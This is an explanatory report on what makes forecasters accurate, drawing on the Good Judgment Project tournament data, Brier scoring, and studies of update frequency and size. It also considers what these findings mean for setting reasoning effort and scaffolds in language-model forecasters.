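# Effort, Updating or Method: What Makes Forecasters Accurate, and What It Implies for AI Forecasters

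## The question, the tournaments and how accuracy is scored

A probability forecast says how likely an uncertain event is, such as a 30% chance that a particular government falls before the end of the year. A single forecast is hard to judge, since events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen, but several hundred from the same source are easier to judge. From 2011, psychologists used large tournaments to find out which people forecast well and what those people do. More recently, computer scientists have begun to run the same kind of test on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can search the web for news and then give a probability.

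Anyone who wants better forecasts, from people or from machines, has to decide whether to put the next hour or dollar into effort or method. Effort means the resources a forecaster uses on a question. For a person these are time, reading and revisions. For a language model they are reasoning, web searches and repeated runs, all of which use inference-time compute, the computation a trained model performs while it answers. Method is the procedure that turns evidence into a probability. It can be explicit, such as starting from the base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past) and adjusting by a stated rule, or looser, such as reading the news and picking a number that feels right.

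With AI, effort and method can each be set almost directly. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering, and developers can change the method by changing the scaffold, the fixed sequence of prompts, tools and calculations they build around a model. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort in two scaffolds. In the looser one, the model alternates between reasoning and searching until it settles on a probability. In the stricter one, it must first derive a base probability, using a quantitative model where one fits the question, then list the developments that calculation leaves out and give each a numerical weight. A formula then produces the forecast. Extra effort costs money whether or not it helps. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026),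 a survey of the field, warns that forecasts built on news and reports can use far more inference-time compute than specialised statistical models and still be no more accurate.

Updating, or revising a forecast over time, is partly effort and partly method. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) separated how often people revise from how far they move each time. Frequent updaters logged in more, attempted more questions and clicked on more news links, which looks like effort. Step size looks like method, because people who moved in small steps were no busier than those who moved in large ones but did better on tests of abstract reasoning, and training made steps smaller. The training did this without telling anyone to make small revisions. As Pavel Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*,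 it taught people to average conflicting evidence and to ask how often similar things had happened before.

### The IARPA tournament and the Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence on human forecasters comes from a single programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched ACE in 2010 and sponsored its forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. IARPA's archived page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, gives the goal as better intelligence forecasts through techniques that "elicit, weight, and combine" the judgements of many analysts. IARPA mainly wanted an accurate pooled forecast, and the researchers added the question of what made individuals accurate.

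Five research teams competed on questions that IARPA chose. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, participants answered about 100 questions a year, and each team sent its forecasts daily to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened. The questions ranged from whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012 to whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt within an eight-week window, and they stayed open for about three and a half months on average.

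The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of days and beat the simple average of its own untrained forecasters who worked alone by 60%. Recruitment, training, teamwork and statistical aggregation (combining several forecasts of the same event into one) all contributed, so these results are of little help to a forecaster deciding whether to read more or to think differently.

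The forecasters were an unusual group of volunteers, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). To enter, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The group was 83% male, with an average age of 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education.

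Volunteers chose which questions to answer but had to answer at least 25 a season to be paid. The pay was a gift certificate of $150 or $250 a season, depending on the year, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards offered status to the best forecasters, but nobody earned more by trying harder. Volunteers therefore chose how much effort to put in, and the amount varied enormously. According to the government case study, ordinary participation took about an hour a week, but many of the project's forecasters spent dozens of hours a week.

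At the end of each season the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and moved them into small teams of their own. After the first year there were 60 of them, in five teams of 12. This group is poor evidence of what makes forecasters accurate, because its members were chosen for scoring well and then worked with others who had also scored well. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's own study of them, attributes their success to a combination of ability, task skills, motivation and a richer working environment.

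The project also ran experiments within the tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament's first year to no training, training in building scenarios, or training in probabilistic reasoning. They crossed these conditions with four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes. Each combination outside the markets had about 177 people.

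### The Brier score

All of these comparisons depend on a way of scoring probabilities. The tournament used the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It takes the probability given to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance, and so gives 25% to its not happening, and the event happens:

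(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. Lower scores are better. The scale runs from 0, for certainty in the right answer, to 2, for certainty in the wrong one, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

Most papers on AI forecasting use a shorter version, which squares only the error on the event itself. Under this version, which Cao and colleagues use, the 75% forecast scores 0.0625 instead of 0.125. For yes/no questions, the shorter version gives exactly half the score of the longer one, so a score of 0.20 is good on the tournament scale but mediocre on the AI scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

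The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes an event is 75% likely, reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125, which is 0.375. Exaggerating to 95% gives 0.005 if the event happens and 1.805 if it does not, for a worse expected score of 0.455. Reporting less than 75% would also worsen the expected score.

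Questions stayed open for months, so the timing of forecasts also affects the score. In the analysis by Atanasov and colleagues, each forecast counts for every following day until the forecaster changes it, and the question's score is the average over those days. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. A forecaster who says 60% on the first day and never returns scores 0.32. Another who starts at 60% and moves to 90% halfway through scores 0.32 for fifty days and 0.02 for the next fifty, an average of 0.17. Part of the benefit of updating therefore comes from averaging the daily scores, provided the revisions go in the right direction.

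Letting people choose their questions creates another problem, because they can get a good average score by sticking to easy ones. One question from 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report an average score of 1.44 for the trained teams on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who skipped the question would have looked better than nearly everyone who answered it.

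The researchers therefore standardise scores within each question. They subtract the average score of everyone who answered it and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those scores spread. A standardised score of −1 means one standard deviation better than the average on that question, however hard the question was. This removes the advantage of picking easy questions, but some selection bias remains because forecasters are compared only with others who chose to answer, and a good standardised score is harder to get on a question that attracts mainly strong forecasters.

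### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by quite different routes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events a well-calibrated person puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that do not. The Brier score splits exactly into these parts and one more:

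Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability depends only on the questions. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues illustrate it with rain, which is harder to forecast in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather is more variable. The other two terms describe the forecaster. In an invented example, three people forecast the same 100 events, 30 of which happen, and their forecasts are scored here on the 0 to 1 scale.

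| Forecaster | What they say | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 60% for 40 events, of which 24 happen; 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| C | Sorts the events as B does, but says 90% instead of 60% | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.186 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anyone distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) points out that a forecaster can always bring the calibration score as close to zero as they like, so it can't serve as a test of expertise, and recommends the Brier score instead. C knows as much as B but loses more than half the value of that knowledge through overconfidence.

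The difference matters for the choice between effort and method because the two faults have different remedies. Recalibration, a statistical correction fitted on past results, could lower C's 90% forecasts to 60% and recover the whole loss without C doing any more research. It can't help A, who has not sorted the events by likelihood at all and needs either more information or a better way of using it.

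### Observed habits and assigned treatments

The tournaments produced two kinds of result about what makes people accurate. One kind is correlational. The project's researchers recorded how long people looked at a question and how often they revised their forecasts, and found that both habits went with better scores. Because the volunteers chose how long to deliberate, this pattern has several possible explanations. Extra time may improve a forecast, or people who already know a lot about politics may enjoy the task, spend longer on it, and be accurate mostly because of what they know. Mellers, Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the links running through engagement have "different causal interpretations", and suggest that engagement could also make forecasters more knowledgeable over time.

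Researchers adjusted for intelligence and knowledge by comparing people with equal test scores, but they could not adjust for enthusiasm, which nobody measured. When pay is flat and people choose how much time to spend, enthusiasm probably explains much of why one person gives an hour a week and another gives thirty.

Training and teamwork, by contrast, were randomly assigned. Enthusiasts were as likely to land in one group as in another, so a lasting difference in accuracy between large groups is good evidence that the training or teamwork caused it. But random assignment gives only the average effect of a whole package, such as a 45-minute training module, without showing which part worked. If trained people also revise their forecasts more often, the training caused the extra revising, but estimating how much of the accuracy gain came through revising still requires assumptions. In the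 second year, the project's untrained group also included some people who had received scenario training in the first, which would tend to make the effect of training look smaller than it was.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks the factors associated with successful forecasting by a mixture of importance and confidence. Making more predictions on the same question comes second, deliberation time third and the one-hour training module seventh. That may be a fair order for recognising a good forecaster, but it doesn't show what to do first, because the items near the top are mostly habits that good forecasters chose for themselves, whereas the project tested the training by experiment.

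### From people to AI forecasters

The tournament findings bear on AI forecasters only through a rough correspondence.

| People in the tournament | AI forecasters | Basis of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation time | Reasoning effort | Observed |
| Revising a forecast | Running the model again | Observed |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | Scaffold | Randomly assigned |
| Talent | Choice of model | Tests and past scores |

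This analogy is weaker in some rows than in others. A person who revises a forecast after a week has another week of news to use, but a model that answers the same question ten times in a minute from the same documents has no new information, so its answers differ only by chance. Taking their median can usefully cancel some of that random variation, but it is closer to polling ten copies of one person than to following events. Running the model again a week later, with a fresh search, is much more like what the tournament's frequent updaters did.

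Training and scaffolds also differ in how consistently they affect forecasts. A volunteer could complete the module in September and forget most of it by March, whereas a scaffold applies the same steps to every question, including those they do not suit.

The AI evidence should be easier to interpret in one respect, because an experimenter can set a model's reasoning effort but could not make half the human volunteers care more. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket at each effort level and under both scaffolds, so neither the model's ability nor the difficulty of the questions could explain a difference between settings. But the experiment covered only one model and 90 questions, all of which resolved in a single month, and another model might respond differently to the same settings.

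## What tournament records show about ability, thinking style and time spent

The fullest comparison of talent and effort in human forecasters is *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, in which Mellers and colleagues studied 743 volunteers over the Good Judgment Project's first two years. The volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions from IARPA. To get stable scores, the researchers included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. This rule also removed people who had lost interest, so the study mostly compares committed forecasters with very committed ones.

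Forecasters did well on average, scoring 0.30 on the tournament's 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better. Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. Forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% by chance.

### Whether the differences last

Forecasters who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on others, so luck explains only part of the spread in their scores. The internal consistency of the standardised Brier scores was 0.88. This statistic would be near 0 if accuracy on some questions were unrelated to accuracy on others, and near 1 if the same people always did best.

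In a simpler check, Mellers and colleagues picked out the best 100 and the worst 100 forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 of them on average, and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The gap between the groups lasted the full two years and averaged 0.54 standard deviations. People who did well on yes/no questions also tended to do well on questions with several possible answers.

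Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reanalysed 515 of the project's forecasters who had worked alone. When they split each person's questions randomly into two halves, accuracy on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. From one season to the next, the correlation was only about 0.45. The difference may arise because how busy and interested a person is can change between seasons, but was presumably about the same for two random halves drawn from the same months.

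### Ability, knowledge and thinking style

The volunteers took tests before each season, and the website recorded their activity during it. The table shows how each measure correlated with the standardised Brier score. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people with higher values on a measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with standardised Brier score | Where the differences came from |
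|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | −0.49 | Forecasters' own choice |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 | Forecasters' own choice |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | Random assignment |
| Raven's matrices (completing visual patterns) | −0.23 | Test before the season |
| Political knowledge, two tests | −0.18 and −0.20 | Test before the season |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 | Random assignment |
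| Cognitive Reflection Test (resisting tempting wrong answers) | −0.15 | Test before the season |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | Questionnaire before the season |
| Number of questions tried | 0.07, not significant | Forecasters' own choice |

Squaring a measure's correlation with accuracy gives the share of the differences in accuracy that the measure accounts for. That share is about 24% for forecasts per question, about 5% for Raven's matrices and 1% for actively open-minded thinking.

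The correlations for ability probably understate how closely it is related to accuracy. Nearly all the volunteers were clever, so differences in intelligence could explain less of the variation in their accuracy. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, close to the 2.18 averaged by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tests were also short and imprecise. At least 86% of the volunteers got each of the three numeracy questions right, so that test could hardly distinguish between them. The usual correction for imprecision divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. It strengthens the correlation for Raven's matrices from −0.23 to about −0.29, and for the second knowledge test from −0.20 to about −0.27.

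The link between intelligence and accuracy weakened as the tournament went on. Scores on Raven's matrices had a correlation of −0.22 with forecasting error on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50, and Mellers and colleagues found much the same when they compared the first and last 30 or 40. The decline fits the theory that people above a moderately high threshold of intelligence can catch up through practice better than the rival theory they considered, that exceptional performers need exceptional intelligence throughout. But the two sets of questions also differed, and some of the most intelligent volunteers may have got bored by the second year.

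Thinking style mattered less than its reputation suggests. Of three style measures, only actively open-minded thinking had a significant link to accuracy, and that link was weak. Most people rated themselves highly on this trait, with an average of 5.91 out of 7. A later review of the project's research, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, correctly lists it among the traits that predicted accuracy.

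The distinction between foxes and hedgehogs is more famous but predicted accuracy less well. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones, and found that the foxes were better calibrated. In the tournament, people's own ratings of how fox-like they were had no significant link with accuracy, and Atanasov and Himmelstein found none either when they added two more years of data. They also correct David Epstein's book *Range*, which says the project picked out its foxiest forecasters, when it actually picked them by their scores.

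Credentials and confidence were no better at predicting accuracy. In the same reanalysis, having an advanced degree correlated at 0.01 with the standardised Brier score, and forecasters' ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.00. People who described themselves as conscientious did slightly worse than others. Among the psychological measures, a composite of reasoning tests was the best predictor, with a correlation of −0.27.

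### How the habits fit in

Mellers and colleagues calculated how well the measures in each group, taken together, predicted accuracy. The multiple correlation was 0.31 for traits (intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness), 0.34 for working conditions (training and teams) and 0.54 for two habits, revising forecasts and deliberating. All the measures together reached 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that these figures would be lower in a fresh sample, because they come from the same data used to fit the predictions.

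The habits also had an advantage over the tests, because the website recorded them while people made the forecasts that the project scored, whereas the tests came beforehand. This doesn't seem to have mattered much for revising. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that how often people revised on one half of their questions predicted their accuracy on the other half just as well as on the same half (−0.32 compared with −0.31).

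Mellers and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of regressions estimated together. Researchers choose which factors may influence which others, then estimate the strength of each link. In their model, intelligence and political knowledge improve accuracy both directly and because intelligent, knowledgeable people revise their forecasts more often. Teamwork improves accuracy directly and because people in teams revise more and deliberate longer. Training and open-mindedness have only direct links to accuracy.

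The strength of an indirect link is the product of the strengths along its route. In the model, about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy and about two fifths of the link between political knowledge and accuracy run through revising. Teamwork has a direct link to accuracy of 0.19, and its indirect links through revising (0.12 × 0.35) and deliberation (0.27 × 0.17) add about 0.09. So nearly a third of the benefit of teams appears to come from making people work harder on their forecasts.

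That last figure is less certain than it looks. The project randomly assigned people to teams, so we can fairly conclude that being in a team made them deliberate longer, but it didn't randomly assign how long they deliberated. Team members could also read their colleagues' articles and arguments, and if they spent the extra time doing so, the apparent effect of time may actually be due to better information. The model can't separate the two effects because the researchers chose the direction of every link before fitting it.

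### Whether more time makes a forecast better

The correlations allow a rough test of the rival explanation that able, keen people both work more and forecast better. If a shared cause were the only link between deliberation and accuracy, their correlation would equal the product of each one's correlation with that cause.

Ability explains little of the −0.30 correlation between deliberation time and the Brier score. Scores on Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.08 with deliberation time and −0.23 with the Brier score, and the product of the two is about −0.02. Political knowledge was almost unrelated to deliberation time, and people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were slightly quicker than others. Being in a team explains more. It had a correlation of 0.28 with deliberation time and −0.30 with the Brier score, which gives −0.08, or over a quarter of the total.

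When Mellers and colleagues put everything into one regression, the figure for deliberation shrank from −0.30 to −0.13, while the figure for revising shrank only from −0.49 to −0.45. Some of the drop for deliberation may be misleading, since people who think longer may revise more as a result, and the regression counts that gain under revising. Still, deliberation looks like the weaker predictor of accuracy.

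Enthusiasm is harder to rule out. By the same arithmetic, it would need a correlation of about 0.55 with both deliberation and accuracy to account for the whole deliberation result, and about 0.7 with both revising and accuracy to account for the revising one. Those correlations would be much stronger than any the tests produced, so enthusiasm alone probably doesn't fully explain the results. It is also an odd rival to effort, because it can't improve a forecast unless it changes what the forecaster does. But it could affect how much a forecaster gains from an extra hour. Someone who has followed Middle Eastern politics for twenty years can draw on that knowledge when spending an hour on a question about Syria, and a bored volunteer might gain much less from the same hour. Enthusiasm also doesn't have to come from an interest in politics. Mellers and colleagues suggest that team members may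 have worked harder for the sake of the group.

The researchers also refitted their path model using only the first forecast each person made on a question. The link between revising and accuracy disappeared, while using only the last forecasts made it stronger. If frequent revisers had some talent that the tests missed, their first forecasts should have been better too, but their advantage appeared later, as they came back to the question. The other links with accuracy, including that of deliberation, stayed strong on first forecasts. That fits the idea that thinking before answering helps, but it would also happen if people who deliberate were better forecasters to begin with.

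Forecasters who return to a question also forecast it when it is easier. Accuracy rises steadily as the resolution date approaches, because possible outcomes are ruled out and news accumulates. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues criticise research on superforecasters for not fully taking time into account.

The deliberation measure records how long someone viewed a question before forecasting, so it may miss reading done elsewhere, and the project collected it only in the second year. The paper's text gives the average in minutes, but a table labels the same number as log-transformed seconds. Readers therefore cannot tell how many minutes the better forecasters spent, or turn the correlation into advice such as "spend ten minutes more". Because of the logarithm, the analysis treats doubling a short time the same as doubling a long one.

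People who tried more questions spent less time on each, with a correlation of −0.25, and were no more accurate. Among the forecasters Atanasov and Himmelstein studied, those who answered more questions were clearly worse, with a correlation of 0.25 between the number of questions and the Brier score. Any benefit from effort seems to go to people who concentrate on a question and return to it.

### Volunteers and paid forecasters

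IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament in which research groups combined human and machine forecasts, ran two seasons with different working conditions, in 2018 and 2019. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from both to test how well forecasters' traits and track records predict their future accuracy. The first season relied on unpaid volunteers, who could forecast as much or as little as they liked, and the paper analysed the 326 who made at least five forecasts. The second used 547 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid.

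Test scores and background accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers and 11% of those between paid workers. Education was the most useful predictor among the volunteers but did not help predict accuracy among the workers, few of whom had a degree. Intelligence predicted accuracy in both groups. Open-mindedness was modestly linked to accuracy among volunteers and had almost no link among the paid workers, but the questionnaire was too unreliable in that group for the result to mean much.

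Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted future accuracy better than all the tests and background information together. Among the volunteers, predictions from traits alone correlated 0.22 with accuracy on later questions, compared with 0.41 for predictions from past performance. Among the paid workers, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.55. Adding the tests to past performance did not improve the predictions for either group.

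Until 40 questions had resolved in the season with volunteers, the number of forecasts someone had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. In the season with paid workers, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that this is because the workers' engagement varied less.

The result doesn't prove that activity was only a sign of enthusiasm and stopped mattering once everyone had the same reason to take part. Even if effort improves forecasts, differences in effort can't explain differences in accuracy when everyone makes a similar effort. To separate the explanations, someone would have to pay randomly chosen forecasters to work longer and see whether they improved.

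Tests are still useful before any questions have resolved. In the volunteer season, a crowd forecast that weighted everyone equally had a Brier score of 0.271. Weighting people by their test results and background lowered it to 0.239, close to the 0.236 from the best combination of tests and past accuracy. In the paid season, weighting by test results and background lowered the score only slightly, from 0.339 to 0.331.

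Atanasov and Himmelstein found that an even better early signal is how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's. Closeness to the crowd on one set of questions, measured only from people's first forecasts, correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on another set. When a statistical model combined this closeness with updating habits, intelligence added almost nothing, and political knowledge, open-mindedness and education dropped out of the model. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that relationships like these are "correlational, not causal" and matter more to tournament organisers than to forecasters who want to improve. A forecaster who moved every forecast towards the crowd's might score better but wouldn't learn much about the world.

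### Newer tests of forecasting ability

Recent tests predict accuracy far better than the project's did. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, one of 170 people and one of another 1,194. Participants took a battery of tests that yielded 20 scores, and forecast the future values of series in areas such as economics, politics and entertainment. A single ability score drawn from the tests correlated with forecast error at −0.71 in the first study and about −0.67 in the second. It accounted for close to half of the variation in error between people, compared with about 5% for Raven's matrices in the tournament.

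Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The researchers recruited the first group through Facebook, so it probably included a wider range of ability than the tournament's graduates. Forecasting a number from its past values is also closer to a reasoning test than judging whether a government will fall. Participants in the first study made all their forecasts in a single survey, so the more motivated ones could not make up for lower ability by following the news for months. Ability may well matter most when people have little chance to make up for it with work, though these studies were not designed to test that.

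The full battery of tests took about 103 minutes, and Merkle and colleagues found that scores on a 17-minute selection still had a correlation of −0.61 with forecast error. One of the most informative tasks measures denominator neglect, the habit of treating 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. The tests were better at distinguishing weak forecasters from average ones than good from excellent.

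*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team at the Forecasting Research Institute led by Mark Himmelstein, takes about an hour and explains 75% of the variation in accuracy in its November 2025 version. Because the test includes real forecasting questions, that figure reflects more than ability. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a former Good Judgment Project participant, reports that in an earlier version the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% and the whole test just over 60%. The top fifth of 2025 test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so the test would have missed many of the people identified over a nine-month season.

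Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives, also predicted accuracy among people with equal scores on general intelligence. Both are close to what this report calls method. The Good Judgment Project's training covered base rates, so some of the ability these tests measure may be a procedure that people can learn.

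## Update frequency, update size and accuracy

Of the habits the Good Judgment Project recorded, revising forecasts had the strongest link with accuracy, but a count of forecasts does not distinguish between different behaviours. Someone who enters five forecasts on one question may be gradually raising their estimate from 30% to 38%, swinging between 20% and 80%, or entering 30% every time. Atanasov and colleagues separated these patterns using data from all four years of the tournament.

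The main sample was 515 people who worked alone, could not see anyone else's forecasts, and changed their own forecast on at least ten questions. It includes future superforecasters only for the seasons before they earned that title. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days. The average participant attempted 113 questions but revised their forecasts on only 43 of them.

If researchers measure revising and accuracy on the same questions, the peculiarities of those questions can create a link between the two. To remove such links, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured revising on one half and accuracy on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with 50 different splits. The procedure can't remove the influence of lasting differences between people, such as intelligence or enthusiasm, because these affect both halves.

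### Frequency, magnitude and confirmation

The paper illustrates its three measures with a question on whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the start of May 2020. An imaginary forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then raises the forecast to 45% and finally lowers it to 9%.

Her update frequency is 3, because the measure counts the first forecast and each change but not the repeat. Her update magnitude is 28 points, the average of her changes of 20 and 36 points. Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the one before. If someone enters only one forecast on a question, their update frequency for that question is 1 and it doesn't affect their update magnitude.

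The average participant made 2.0 forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time, and 19% of their entries were confirmations. All three habits were very stable. The correlation between participants' behavior on one half of their questions and the other half was 0.98 for update frequency, 0.83 for confirmation and 0.79 for update size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

Update frequency and magnitude were only weakly correlated (−0.26). Forecasters who updated often tended to make smaller updates, but many made frequent large updates or infrequent small ones. Frequent updaters also confirmed their forecasts more (a correlation of 0.51), presumably because both require returning to the website.

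### How much the habits predict

Across the two halves of questions, update magnitude had a correlation of 0.45 with the standardised Brier score, and update frequency had a correlation of −0.32. People who updated in small steps and people who updated often therefore both tended to be more accurate. The correlation with frequency is weaker than the −0.49 that Mellers and colleagues found in the first two years, probably because the two studies used different seasons and different rules for including people.

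Atanasov and colleagues put all three habits into one regression to show how much each matters, then converted the results to ordinary Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The table shows how that score would change if one habit changed by a standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
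|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 1.1 forecasts per question: 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts per question: 0.33 |
| Update magnitude | 10-point steps: 0.33 | 31-point steps: 0.39 |
| Confirmation | 1% of entries: 0.35 | 37% of entries: 0.37 |

In the same regression, training lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.34. The project assigned only the training at random, so these numbers don't show that revising more often improves accuracy more than training does.

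When the researchers adjusted for test scores, which they had for 382 people, update magnitude remained the strongest predictor of accuracy and update frequency still predicted it, but the link with confirmation shrank to almost nothing. Among the test scores, fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems) predicted accuracy, while political knowledge and open-mindedness did not.

They then added each person's accuracy on the other half of the questions, which should capture much of whatever talent the tests missed. The coefficient on frequency shrank to about half its original size, at −0.037, and the coefficient on magnitude shrank to about a quarter, at 0.024. The paper's text gives the magnitude coefficient a minus sign, which would mean that larger updates went with better accuracy, but the coefficient is positive in the paper's table and in 97 of the 100 regressions from the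 random splits.

Splitting the sample at the median of frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and of magnitude (19 points) gives four groups.

| Group | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large steps, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small steps, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
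| Large steps, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The gap between the best and worst groups is 0.140. Calibration accounts for 0.021 of it, which recalibrating the forecasts afterward could remove. The other 0.119, or 85%, comes from discrimination and reflects information that the group making frequent, small updates had or used and the others didn't.

### Good first forecasts and later improvement

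Frequent revisers and small-step revisers have different advantages. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first forecast on a question separately from their last.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more frequent | No reliable difference (0.007) | 0.181 better |
| One standard deviation smaller steps | 0.121 better | 0.044 better |

Accuracy differences are measured in standardised Brier scores. Forecasters who revised often started no more accurate than anyone else and ended up well ahead. Those who revised in small steps were ahead from the start, but their lead narrowed over time. The same pattern appears when each question's life is divided into thirds. The coefficient for frequency goes from −0.036 in the first third to −0.119 in the last, while the coefficient for magnitude falls from 0.101 to zero.

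These regressions hold the other habits constant, which can sometimes produce odd results, but the plain correlations agree. Atanasov and Himmelstein reanalysed the same 515 people and found that frequency had a correlation of −0.09 with the Brier score of first forecasts and −0.44 with that of last forecasts. For magnitude, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.35. (Their appendix swaps the labels of the two habits, as a comparison with the chapter's main results shows.)

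The natural interpretation is that people make small updates because their first forecast was already good. If an event turns out to be nearly certain, someone who starts at 60% has to move much further than someone who starts at 85%. If so, update size mostly reflects how much of the initial error was left to correct, along with some awareness of how far to trust one's earlier judgement.

Frequent revisers scored higher on political knowledge and open-mindedness but not on fluid intelligence, while small-step revisers scored higher on fluid intelligence but not on the other two. Writing in Scientific American, Atanasov compares frequent revisers to Aesop's tortoise and small-step revisers to the hare.

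Update frequency is also associated with effort, although the strongest evidence for this is close to circular. Frequent updaters logged in far more often per question, but forecasters have to log in again to revise a forecast later. Clicks on the website's news links are better evidence that they were gathering information. Update frequency was associated with these clicks, but much more weakly than with logins (standardised coefficients of 0.11 and 0.71). The click data cover only two of the four seasons and miss anything people read elsewhere.

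### How the scoring rewards revision

The tournament's scoring could produce some of the frequent revisers' advantage even if they had no special insight. Suppose two people both start at 60% on an event that goes on to happen. One never comes back. The other moves to 80% a third of the way through the question and to 95% after two thirds. On the 0 to 2 scale, the scores for each third are:

| Forecaster | First third | Second third | Last third | Average |
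|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Revises twice | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.135 |

Their first forecasts were equally good, but the reviser's final score is less than half the other's. If the event had not happened, the same two revisions would have led to a much worse average score, about 1.27 compared with 0.72 for the person who stayed at 60%. So revising improves the score only if the evidence justifies it.

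The Brier score gives an exact price for failing to revise. If a forecast stands at *p* and the evidence now supports *q*, the expected cost of leaving it alone is, for every day it stays there,

2 × (*q* − *p*)²

Ignoring news that justifies a 5-point change adds a penalty of only 0.005 a day, while ignoring news that justifies a 20-point change adds 0.08, sixteen times as much. Overreacting by 20 points also adds 0.08. A single small revision therefore improves accuracy very little, so the forecasters who made small revisions can't have owed much of their success to them. This fits the finding that their lead came from their first forecasts.

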